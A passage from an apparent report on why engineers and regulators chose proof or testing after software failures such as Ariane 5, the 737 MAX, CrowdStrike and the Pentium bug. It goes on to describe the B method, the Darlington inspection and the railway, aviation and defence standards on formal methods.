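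In this respect the engineers went further than the board had asked. The accident probably helped the tool's adoption but cannot have prompted its invention, which came three years earlier. The analysis also took up staff time, because it raised false alarms. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 10, *y* is always *x* + 1, and the program divides by *y* − *x*, then the divisor is always 1. But a tool that tracks only ranges calculates that *y* lies between 1 and 11 and *y* − *x* between −9 and 11, so it warns of a division by zero. Because of such false alarms, Astrium gave up its plan to use the first tool on the safety software of a cargo spacecraft. A newer analyser raised no false alarms on a version of that software once engineers had added some protections and facts about the program. It checked 8,000 lines in two and a half minutes.

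A warning about the faulty conversion might not have saved the rocket, because the engineers' analysis had already identified that variable as one of seven at risk, and they had found reasons to dismiss the risk. A proof tool helps with this only if one person has to state the assumed range of speeds and another compares it with the planned flight.

Some software engineers drew a similar lesson, arguing that a written precondition on the reused routine would have revealed the problem at once because any good quality team would have checked it. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* objects that this depends on a chain of events, starting with the original programmers writing down the right condition. The record supports the objection, since the partners had agreed on their assumption but the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers.

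One expert, Le Lann (1996), did ask for proof. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann rejected the board's verdict of software errors and blamed the engineering of the whole system. Le Lann wanted engineers to turn the customer's needs and the rocket's environment into a precise problem, and then prove, before anyone wrote code, that correct modules would together solve it. Engineers would have listed horizontal speed as an external quantity from the start, with limits for Ariane 5. This approach answers the objection that proof covers only the code. But it too depends on someone listing the right quantities, and Le Lann acknowledged that such methods had emerged only recently.

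### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added an automatic system, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measured this angle. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and the system repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

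The program met its requirements, so a proof against them would have succeeded. This fits the pattern that Rushby found in earlier flight software failures. The program would have immediately failed a check against a different rule, that no single faulty sensor may cause repeated nose-down commands, and that check needed no advanced mathematics. The crew's response was harder to check. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds. A proof could include that reaction time as an assumption, but only trials with ordinary pilots, facing the alarms that a false reading sets off, could show whether it was realistic.

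Reuse contributed to this failure too. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But unlike the new version, the tanker's compared two sensors. Kroll and colleagues also blame business pressure, which they say led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around the new system.

Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The larger response was a December 2020 law on who checks a manufacturer's work. Congress had earlier encouraged the FAA to delegate certification to manufacturers' employees, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). The new law kept this arrangement but restricted it. Under the law, the FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design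 feature until it has validated the feature's underlying assumptions about human behaviour, according to *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2020). From 2022, the FAA also had to approve each new employee a manufacturer chose to act on the agency's behalf.

Other provisions dealt with the pressure on those employees. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists fines for supervisors who interfere with them, FAA advisers to support them, and an independent review of Boeing's fitness to do delegated work. Manufacturers must assess the safety of flight controls on new and modified designs, using realistic pilot response times, and run safety management systems, which are routines for finding and reducing risks. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V* explains that airlines already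 had to run these systems, and that each system must include a confidential way for employees to report problems.

These measures address what went wrong, since a weak system of checks had failed to catch the wrong assumptions about sensors and pilots. They do not require anyone to prove anything about software. They also took effect slowly. The FAA issued its rule on manufacturers' safety management only in April 2024, three months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts.

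### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the American security company CrowdStrike caused more than eight million Windows computers to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's program, Falcon, watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, where an error crashes the whole computer. Falcon loads early in startup, so the computers crashed again each time they restarted.

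CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how a missing value crashed its Falcon software. Falcon compares events on a computer with patterns that the company sends out as data, often and without changing the program. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that gathered the details of each event supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every such pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never looked up the missing value. The update of 19 July contained a pattern with a specific condition in field 21. The program tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, treated whatever was in memory there as an address, and crashed.

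The update had passed several checks. The company's twelve automated test cases all used the wildcard, as did the first patterns sent to customers. The Content Validator program checked the new patterns but assumed that 21 values would be available. Falcon itself had passed Microsoft's certification tests, but each new version is tested with the pattern files current at the time, and the 19 July file came later.

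Of the four faults, this one suits formal verification best. The rule that a program never reads past the end of a list is the same for every product, so CrowdStrike's engineers could have checked it without foreseeing this danger. A proof would have had to show that the requested position was at most 20, and it would have failed because nothing in the program guaranteed that. But if the engineers had examined only the pattern-matching code and assumed a list of 21, the length used in the validator, the proof would have succeeded and missed the fault. To catch it, they would have had to include the code that built the list.

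CrowdStrike published six findings, each with at least one remedy. By 27 July its build tools rejected any pattern type whose number of fields did not match the number of inputs. A runtime check now prevents the program from reading beyond the list of inputs. New tests put a real condition in every field, and the company fuzzed the faulty pattern type. It tests each new pattern individually, releases it to a small group of machines, and extends it to larger groups only if those machines stay healthy. Customers can choose when to receive updates. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code and commissioned an independent review of its development and release process.

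The staged release would have limited the damage most. If the first group had been 1% of the eight million machines, about 80,000 would have crashed, and the company could have withdrawn the update before the others received it. Staging would have worked against any fault that crashes computers quickly, whatever its cause. However, the company sent patterns out so fast to protect against new attacks, and staging delays that protection.

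The recommendations and actions match closely in this case because the company wrote both. When the analysis appeared on 6 August, the company had promised some of the fixes by set dates but not yet finished them. It wrote that each pattern should be released in stages, but did not explain why it had not done this before, when it was responsible for millions of machines. An outside investigator would probably have pressed for an explanation.

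CrowdStrike's new build check comes close to a proof, although the company did not mention proof. The check rules out one kind of mismatch for every run of the program, as do the type checks that Brookings counts among formal methods.

### Why nobody required proof

The most obvious explanation is that the faults lay where proving code correct helps least, such as in requirements, reuse, management and release practice. The table compares the four failures on this point.

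| Failure | Rule that would have exposed the fault | Would a proof against the developer's own specification have caught it? | Remedy that limits damage from unknown faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | No strong beam without the target in place | No adequate specification existed | Hardware lock and automatic cut-off |
| Ariane 5 | Converted values fit into 16 bits on Ariane 5's trajectory | No, the specification left the trajectory out | Sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error |
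| 737 MAX | No repeated nose-down commands because of one faulty sensor | No, the software met its requirements | System acts once for each steep climb |
| CrowdStrike | No reading past the end of a list | Yes, if the proof covered the code that built the list | Staged release |

The explanation fits the 737 MAX completely and Ariane 5 fairly well, but it fits the others badly. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements. CrowdStrike's crash was also a coding error, although its release practice turned one bad file into a worldwide outage. Neither the regulator nor the company asked for a proof in either case, even though these two cases should have produced the strongest calls for one if the location of the fault decided the remedy.

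A simpler explanation is that people chose tests because they took less work and were more familiar. This fits the Therac-25, where the FDA was still struggling to obtain an ordinary test plan, and CrowdStrike, which needed a repair within days. It also explains why developers used formal techniques where they took little work. Astrium kept an automatic analyser for Ariane 5 but abandoned it for the cargo spacecraft when handling the false alarms took too much work, and CrowdStrike added a check that runs automatically at every build.

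Testing can be expensive. Bouissou and colleagues put it at half of the development cost of most critical systems. Some of the other remedies were also burdensome. Clinics stopped routine treatment with the Therac-25 for about six months, and the aviation law imposed years of extra work on Boeing and the FAA. Some investigators were already familiar with formal proof. The Ariane board included Gilles Kahn of INRIA, known for work on the mathematical meaning of programs, and Colin O'Halloran, a British specialist in software verification. Both signed a report that recommended realistic tests and outside reviewers.

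Cost and habit therefore explain much of the Therac-25 and CrowdStrike responses, while the location of the fault explains the aviation law and most of the Ariane recommendations. Neither explains the last column of the table. After each failure, engineers or regulators also wanted protection against faults that nobody had yet found. A proof of one rule gives little such protection, whereas a hardware lock or a staged release works even if the next fault is different. Miller made this argument explicitly in 1987, but in the other three cases it can only be inferred from the remedies.

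Four famous failures are too few to show how much each reason counts in general. They do suggest that developers and regulators would be more likely to choose proof when the correct behaviour is easy to state, a repair in the field is very expensive, and no outer safeguard can catch the error. All three conditions held for Intel in 1994, when its processors were found to divide incorrectly.

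## Case histories: where proof replaced part of the testing

Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, and for more than a year hardly anyone outside the company knew. Intel later replaced much of its testing with proof. The builders of driverless trains in Paris also dropped some of their tests, although no accident had prompted the change. In Canada, a nuclear regulator's doubts led to a mathematical inspection of software that was already finished.

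### The missing entries in the Pentium's division table

Earlier Intel processors calculated a quotient one binary digit at a time. The Pentium worked in base four, which gave it two binary digits per step. At each step it used the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient in a table with 2,048 entries. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The choice could be quick and approximate because a negative digit at the next step could correct one that was slightly too large.

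This works only for small errors. Let *r* be the remainder divided by the divisor, which the method keeps between −8/3 and 8/3. The processor subtracts the digit *q* and multiplies the result by four, so the next value is 4(*r* − *q*). If *r* is 2.6, the correct digit is 2 and the next value is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is within the range. If the table gives 0 instead, the next value is 10.4. Subtracting even the largest digit, 2, then gives 4 × 8.4 = 33.6, and later digits can never correct the error.

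Sixteen entries in the chip's division table held 0 when they should have held 2. *Intel's $475 million error*, which reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, traces the wrong entries to a mathematical mistake. The processor truncated the remainder before looking it up, so the lookup could land one row too low. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between digits by one-eighth, but they also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was. Eleven of the wrong entries did no harm because, by luck, no division could reach them. A division could reach the other five only after several unlikely steps in a row, which happened about once in nine billion random divisions. By then the first digits of the answer were already right, and the error usually fell in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

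By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding the fault. The chip had a circuit for testing the table, but it checked only that the table held the values the designers intended. A proof that the table matched the designers' formula would also have succeeded without exposing the fault. The proof would have had to start from the definition of division to expose it.

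There are two other accounts of the cause. Intel blamed a script that had dropped a few entries while copying the table. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next design, wrote that engineers had relied on a faulty proof to shrink an older table, and that the testers had trusted them. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects both accounts because the missing entries follow the wrong boundary exactly and the older processor had no such table.

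Intel's own testers found the error in May 1994. The company thought it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. In October a number theorist, Professor Nicely, found that three different Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's support line dismissed his report, so he wrote to computer magazines. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a new chip, at a cost of $475 million. Intel had estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM said it could happen every few days. Intel's estimate was probably more accurate, so most of the loss came from how the company treated its customers rather than from wrong answers.

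### How Intel came to drop tests

Intel's first concerted attempt to prove such circuits correct, on the Pentium Pro of 1995, covered floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and for very large or small numbers. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describe it as essentially a one-off research project.

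Intel made proof part of product development with the Pentium 4, launched in 2000. The team kept more than 10,000 proofs and reran them as the design changed. Proofs found just over 100 of the 7,855 logic faults that Intel recorded before it made the first chips, and other checks found the rest. But the team believed about 20 of the faults found by proof would have escaped every other check at that stage. One was a multiplication fault that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts. The engineers thought this fault, or a similar one affecting addition, could have led to another recall.

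The next team, which worked on the Core 2, extended the proofs to almost all the calculations in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the computing for every instruction. The team also began to reduce testing there.

Intel normally tests a new design in three stages. Engineers start with easy inputs, then move to deliberately hard ones. Most of the work is in the last stage, coverage-driven testing, in which they list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until they have covered as many as possible. For the execution cluster of the Core i7, they kept the easy tests, ran a moderate number of hard ones, and dropped coverage-driven testing.

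They used symbolic simulation instead, which feeds variables rather than particular zeros and ones into a model of the circuit and calculates a formula for the output. For example, a circuit that should output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ needs four ordinary runs to cover every case. A single symbolic run with inputs *a* and *b* gives the formula "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*", which the tool compares with the specification. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one. Formulas for multiplication and division grow too large for a single symbolic run, so the engineers had to split those proofs into stages.

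The cluster carries out more than 2,700 distinct micro-instructions, and much of the work went into specifying them. Five to eight people worked on the project at a time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say this effort was comparable to that of an ordinary testing team, perhaps slightly larger. Three faults reached the manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster in the design. This comparison is rough because the clusters do different work, and it comes from Intel's own engineers.

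The proofs missed two more faults, which tests of the full chip caught. Three of the five misses came from wrong or incomplete specifications, and two from proofs that the team had not finished in time. In one case the circuit correctly followed an agreed protocol for exchanging signals with a neighbouring cluster, but the protocol itself produced the wrong kind of error report. The proofs also relied on assumptions about the signals arriving from the rest of the chip. The engineers turned each assumption into an automatic check, ran the checks during the full-chip tests, and had to correct many of the assumptions as a result.

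Kaivola and colleagues argue on economic grounds for replacing tests with proofs rather than doing both. If a company still runs its full test programme, the tests find most faults and get the credit, and finding the few that remain takes a very thorough and costly proof effort. Proving only part of a cluster saves little. Coverage-driven testing finds unforeseen faults while working towards the situations on its list, so engineers still have to run those tests for the parts they have proved. The saving comes only when they drop the tests for the whole cluster. By the time of the Core i7, Intel had years of reusable proofs that made this practical.

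### How much the recall explains

The chip industry was already using formal methods before Nicely discovered the division bug, so the bug alone may not explain Intel's turn to proof. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), published a year before his discovery, included hardware verification at Inmos, the maker of the transputer processor, among its twelve cases. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, NASA paid the research institute SRI International to apply a theorem prover to the AAMP5, an avionics processor made by Rockwell Collins. The AAMP5 had about 500,000 transistors, compared with the Pentium's 3.1 million.

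The recall helps explain when Intel started using proof and on which circuits. The Pentium Pro project dealt with the same kind of circuit that had failed, and the Pentium 4 team chose its targets partly because faults in those areas had reached customers before. The recall explains the Core i7 decision much less well, since that came well over a decade later and Kaivola and colleagues attribute it to the success of the earlier proofs. Intel would probably have adopted proof without the recall, but later and with less money.

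Intel also found a cheaper way to repair chips. The Pentium's microcode, the built-in program that carries out complex instructions, could not be changed after the chip was made. Intel had given the Pentium Pro room for up to 60 replacement micro-instructions for its own debugging. After the recall, it realized it could use this space to correct chips already in customers' computers. Like CrowdStrike's staged release, this gives some protection against faults nobody has found yet.

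### More trains on the same track in Paris

Line A of the RER, the Paris regional express network, was the most overloaded line in the city. To relieve the overcrowding, the transport authority, RATP, wanted to run a train every two minutes instead of every two and a half, which would carry 25% more passengers and save the cost of another line. A new system called SACEM would compare each train's speed and position with those of the train ahead and brake automatically if the driver went too fast. Trains began running at the shorter interval in May 1989.

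SACEM was the first French railway system with safety-critical software. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom, the lead contractor, told Craigen and colleagues that he chose mathematical methods because nobody could test the software exhaustively.

The engineers began with Hoare logic. For each procedure, they wrote down what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, then showed that the code leads from one to the other. For example, if a procedure subtracts the braking distance from the distance to the train ahead, and the braking distance is the smaller of the two, the result must be positive. They found faults this way, some of them dangerous, but the method was cumbersome, and they could not tell whether the proved pieces were consistent with each other. They therefore specified the system again from the top down, using the newer B method. Comparing the two descriptions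 revealed 15 to 20 differences.

They verified about 9,000 of the 15,000 lines. Proof and the second specification took 54% of the checking effort, and tests took the rest. GEC Alsthom reported that "No savings were made on testing", unsurprisingly, since the proofs came after the code and covered only the main functions. B could not express time limits, so RATP had to use simulations for those.

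For Line 14, RATP's first fully automated metro line, the engineers developed the safety-critical software in B from the start.

### Refinement in the B method

A developer who uses B starts with a short mathematical description of what the program must do and turns it into code in stages, called refinements. Each stage produces proof obligations. Take an invented controller for a line with 100 sections of track:

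1. **Specify.** The program's state records which section each train is in. The invariant, a condition that must always hold, is that no two trains share a section. When a train asks to enter section *s*, the program may refuse, or it may move the train there if *s* is empty. The developer must prove that the invariant still holds afterwards. It does, because the train is alone in *s* and no other train has moved.
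2. **Remove choices.** The specification doesn't say when to refuse. The developer decides that the program will grant every request for an empty section, and proves that this never does anything the specification forbids.
3. **Change the data.** Searching through all the trains is slow, so the developer adds a row of 100 true-or-false values. A linking condition says that value *i* is true exactly when there is a train in section *i*. To grant a request, the program sets value *s* to true and the value for the train's old section to false. The developer must prove that the linking condition still holds, which requires the old section to be empty now. The invariant guarantees this, since no other train was sharing it.
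4. **Translate.** Once the text contains only simple, deterministic instructions, a tool translates it into an ordinary programming language.

If the programmer forgot to clear the old section, the proof would fail at the third stage. The first specification would still accept a program that refused every request, because no trains would move and so none would collide. A developer could rule this out by adding requirements to the specification, but running the whole system would also reveal the problem immediately.

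ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, give the figures for Line 14. The software took more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved over 90% of these automatically, and people had to work on 8.1%, or about 2,250. The shuttle at Roissy airport was a larger project, with 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but people had to prove only 3.3% of them, about 1,440. In both projects, a tool generated the final program in the language Ada from the B text.

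Neither project ran unit tests on the safety-critical parts. A unit test checks one small piece of a program against its specification on chosen inputs, and the proofs had already shown that these parts met their specifications for every permitted input. The engineers kept the integration tests, which run the parts together, and the tests of the whole system, because the proofs depended on many assumptions about sensors, brakes and people.

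Siemens later used B for a subway line in New York and concluded that development had cost less overall than with conventional methods. That is the supplier's own judgement, and one of ter Beek's co-authors works for the company that develops the main B tool. In their history, ter Beek and co-authors also write that industrial use of B for software has declined outside the railways, and they name the required expertise and the cost of the proofs as obstacles.

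### The Darlington licence

The Darlington nuclear power station, east of Toronto, has two independent shutdown systems for each of its four reactors. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that stops the reaction. These were the first shutdown systems in Canada to rely entirely on software to determine when to shut down. The utility, Ontario Hydro, had expected computers to save about a million Canadian dollars.

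The regulator had no objection in principle in 1982, but by 1987 it doubted that it could license the result. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) says that the regulator had no experience in judging such software. The developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had also made the Therac-25, whose last overdose had happened only months earlier, but the people whom Craigen and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for the regulator's doubts. The chief ones were that the software was more complex than the regulator had expected, that its documents were poor, and that the developers had not always followed their own quality plan.

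The regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who recommended a redesign. Ontario Hydro and the developer refused. They said that the code had a good record and that rewriting it might introduce new faults. In January 1989 Parnas proposed a way out of the deadlock:

- One team rewrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions.
- A second team worked from the code and made tables of what each routine actually did.
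- A third team compared the two sets and investigated every difference.

Suppose the reactor must shut down when a reading is 100 or more, may run when it is 95 or less, and otherwise stays as it was. If the programmer wrote "more than 100", the table made from the code shows "stays as it was" for a reading of exactly 100, and engineers can find the mismatch by comparing the table with the requirements. They then have to decide whether it matters for safety.

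They did nearly all of this by hand, using a spreadsheet to lay out the tables, and the work filled 25 thick binders for each shutdown system. No machine checked the proofs, so this was a formal method but not formal verification in the strict sense. The inspection did not replace any tests, and the regulator had random tests added.

Craigen and colleagues estimate that the effort took 35 person-years and cost about C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, first puts the cost at over $18 million and then at upwards of $30 million. Kelly worked on the inspection, but the $18 million seems to be a rough calculation that assumes 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The delay probably cost more than any of these estimates. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the software held up the licence for at least two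 or three months, and perhaps as long as a year, while interest alone cost C$20 million a month. The interest during the delay therefore came to at least C$40 million, although mechanical problems also delayed the station.

The participants disagreed about what they had gained. Parnas said that the inspection found a major error which earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and the developer said that nobody had found a safety problem and that they had needed the mathematics only to get the licence. Kelly agrees that safety did not improve, and adds that the inspection did not cover the compiler, the timing or the small operating system underneath. Both sides could be right, because a serious coding error would not necessarily stop a reactor from shutting down.

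The regulator allowed full power in February 1990, on condition that Ontario Hydro later redesign the software. Without a redesign, almost any change would have meant repeating the whole inspection. For the new version, the engineers wrote mathematical requirements first, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which replaced one very large step with two smaller ones. The regulator audited the result by examining in detail a part of the finished work that the developers could not predict.

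RATP and the Canadian regulator could keep a product out of service until they were satisfied with it, a power that nobody had used over the Pentium. This gave developers a reason to pay for proof without an accident or a recall. But if the authority had not said in advance what would satisfy it, a developer could finish a product and then fail to get it approved. Ontario Hydro had finished its software before it learned what the regulator would accept. In the letter granting the licence, the regulator told it to agree on a standard before starting the redesign.

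## How standards came to require, accept or drop proof

With a published standard, developers know before they write any code what the authority will accept, which can spare them the trouble that Ontario Hydro had at Darlington. Bowen and Stavridou (1992) reviewed the current and draft standards that dealt with formal methods at the time. Four regimes have run long enough to compare. The European railway standard highly recommends proof, and the aviation guidelines accept it in place of some tests. The British Ministry of Defence required it for some years and then stopped. In computer security, evaluators required it only for the top grade, which few products ever reached.

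### "Highly recommended" on the railways

For two decades, EN 50128 was the European standard for software in railway signalling. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, approved the first edition in November 2000 and gave its members three years to withdraw conflicting national rules, according to the foreword of *EN 50128:2001* (2001). The standard sorts software by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 for software whose failure would be most dangerous. Its tables grade each technique for each level.

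The second edition of EN 50128 grades formal methods and formal proof as "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4 and mostly "recommended" at level 2, according to Boulanger and Ochem's *AdaCore Technologies for CENELEC EN 50128 2011*. Some other techniques are mandatory at levels 3 and 4, including tests of the finished software's functions and performance. The first edition also highly recommended formal methods at the top two levels. These grades do not support the statement in ter Beek and colleagues' 2026 history that the standard made formal methods mandatory at the highest level.

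AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide from a company that sells programming and proof tools, explains that a developer must use a mandatory technique but may replace a highly recommended one after giving reasons. An assessor who dislikes the reasons can make this difficult, so a high recommendation is stronger than ordinary advice, but it still does not make proof a requirement.

For single components, functional tests have the same grade as formal proof. A developer can therefore argue that a proof makes the component tests unnecessary, but still has to test the finished software. The engineers of Line 14 in Paris had already divided the work this way. Trains with partly proved software had been running in Paris for more than ten years when the first edition appeared, so the committee was largely recording a practice that a demanding customer had already paid for.

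The second edition, from 2011, also settled how far an assessor may rely on a tool. The first had called for certified compilers without making clear what certification involved. The second sorts tools by the damage their faults could do. A text editor's faults affect neither the checks nor the final program, so the developer only has to identify the editor. A proof tool could wrongly accept a bad program, so the developer must also justify choosing it, supply a manual and control the versions. A translator from B into Ada could put an error into the program itself, so the developer needs evidence that its output is right.

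Many railway companies avoided formal methods even though the standard highly recommended them and set rules for tools. *Specification of formal development demonstrator* (Mazzanti, 2020) reports an industry survey from a European research programme. Companies named the learning curve and the unclear ratio of costs to benefits as obstacles, and managers considered starting too risky. So nearly twenty years after the standard's first edition, a company could still satisfy its assessors with signalling software built without proof.

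The successor, EN 50716, also covers software on board trains. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards, and the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), cancels EN 50128 from that day. Genorma's *EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists the new text as a harmonised standard under the EU directive on rail interoperability, so a manufacturer that follows it can presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to ter Beek and colleagues, EN 50716 keeps the recommendations on formal methods and puts more weight on modelling.

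The committee writes in the introduction that nobody knows how to prove a fairly complex safety program free of faults, and it singles out mistakes in the specification and the design. This is compatible with recommending formal proof, because a proof can show that the code meets its specification, while the committee's main worry is the specification itself. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify the standard's provisions on AI without changing its fundamental requirements.

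### Credit for proof in aviation

Aircraft makers have a financial reason to look for alternatives to testing. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, cite an estimate that projects under DO-178B could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. The update, DO-178C, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. It doesn't require developers to use formal methods, but allows them to do so for a few small purposes or as the main evidence for many of the standard's objectives.

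Rushby described how the rule about exercising the code with tests also helps to expose code that should not be there and gaps in the requirements. A proof doesn't run the program, so the DO-333 supplement replaces this rule with four other activities.

Take an invented routine that limits a pilot's flap setting to between 0 and 40 degrees. A request below 0 gives 0, a request above 40 gives 40, and anything else passes through unchanged. To claim credit for a proof, the engineers would have to do the following:

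- Prove each requirement for every permitted input, and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- Check that the requirements give an output for every input. If someone had written "less than 40" for the middle case, no requirement would cover a request for exactly 40.
- Show that the output depends only on the inputs named in the design. If the flap setting also changed with the cabin temperature, this analysis would reveal it.
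- Search for code that no requirement accounts for, such as a forgotten debugging routine. They have to do this by review or some other non-formal analysis, because a practical formal tool would miss some of it.

Together these recover most, but not all, of what the omitted tests would have shown. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement, so if nobody thought about flaps at high speed, the proof will not cover that case.

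Airbus had started using proof long before the supplement existed. From 2001, a group there moved proof tools from research projects to the teams that write flight software. The teams used a technique called unit proof for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. An engineer states what must be true before and after each small routine runs, as in Hoare logic, writes the routine in C, and gives both to a tool that tries to prove that they agree. Unit proof replaced the corresponding unit tests. DO-178B did not provide for it, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative means of compliance.

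Airbus proves properties of the C code, so it also analyses the compiler's output to check that they still hold there. It tests how the routines work together, their timing and their use of the hardware, because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot write that even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change. They give no figures for Airbus, and their co-authors include an Airbus expert and a tool developer.

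The figures from Dassault, the French maker of Falcon business jets, are more useful. Its engineers tried using proof to show that flight-control software could cope with abnormal inputs. They had a few hundred conditions to prove. A tool that tracks ranges of values proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting this up took an expert about a month. The manual analysis it replaced also took about a month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release, so proof saved about a month on each release after the first. Over ten releases, that would save about nine person-months, minus the time needed to update the proofs when the design changes substantially.

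Even without credit, developers can save on tests by leaving fewer faults for testers to find. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, describes the mission computer of Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft, developed under DO-178B. Lockheed's engineers wrote the specification in tables with exact meanings and the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof. According to Amey, the cost fell to a quarter of what Lockheed had expected, mostly because testers found so few faults that they rarely had to repeat tests. Amey worked for Praxis, the company behind SPARK, and Lockheed's original estimate may have been high, but his explanation is plausible because each repair at the standard's most demanding level leads to another round of expensive tests.

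### The British defence requirement

In May 1989 the British Ministry of Defence circulated a draft of Defence Standard 00-55, which would require suppliers of safety-critical software for military equipment to specify and verify it formally. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, recount that several defence companies tried to have the draft withdrawn. The ministry issued it anyway in 1991, as an interim standard, and kept the requirement in the full version of 1997. Of the four regimes, this one came closest to a general requirement for proof.

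Amey remembers that at the launch of the interim standard, one industry representative after another said it could not work, and none offered an alternative. He suggests that managers ask their best programmers about new methods, and that these programmers owe their standing to the old ones. That may partly explain the opposition, though a company with a fixed-price contract could see that proof was a risk without asking its programmers.

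The ministry tried the standard on SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can land safely in the current wind and sea. Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK, and proved that the two agreed. The proofs were partial, since they didn't show that every routine would finish. Proof found more errors per hour of work than unit testing did, and much of the benefit came from proofs about the specification, before anyone had written code. Amey reports no errors from the sea trials and early use. A few problems appeared late. For example, the system had to keep working while someone replaced a circuit board, and a specification in Z could not express that.

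SHOLIS suggests that suppliers could meet the standard at a reasonable cost, at least for a system of that size and with a supplier already skilled in proof. The ministry still dropped the requirement. In 2004 it merged 00-55 into a more general standard that calls for a safety case and lets the developer choose the methods. 00-55 later returned in a third issue, which recommended civil standards such as DO-178 and IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Jones and Thomas do not explain the change. The most likely reason is that the ministry bought from companies that also had civil and foreign customers, and a rule specific to one country's armed forces made their products more expensive or kept them out of the competition.

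Industry had more success keeping formal methods optional in IEC 61508 itself. At the standard's highest safety level, a safety function in continuous use may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, tests alone cannot show that a function meets this limit, yet the standard only recommends formal methods at this level. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory.

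Some of this resistance came from worry about what regulators would require later, and had little to do with whether proof works. NATS, which runs British air traffic control, had been very pleased with an earlier system that Praxis built from a formal specification. When NATS was considering SPARK and formal proofs for a new system, Thomas heard someone at a meeting object that the regulator might always ask for such strong evidence once it had seen it. NATS went ahead, and the system came into service. The objection was sensible from a buyer's point of view, and it means a company may avoid proof even on a project where it would be worthwhile.

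### The top grades in computer security

The American military wrote the first influential rules on proof for computer security. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1983, known as the Orange Book, graded systems by how well they could keep secrets from users without clearance. The highest class, A1, required essentially the same security functions as the class below it, but stronger evidence. The developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system, and show, by proof where tools allowed, that the specification satisfied the policy. A less formal comparison was enough to show that the code matched the specification.

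In *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems*, a 1992 report for a US national laboratory, Williams found that Americans had applied proofs of correctness mainly to secure systems, while Europeans tended to use formal notation without the proofs, on a wider range of products. Williams doubted that proofs were mature enough to go into standards for safety-critical software.

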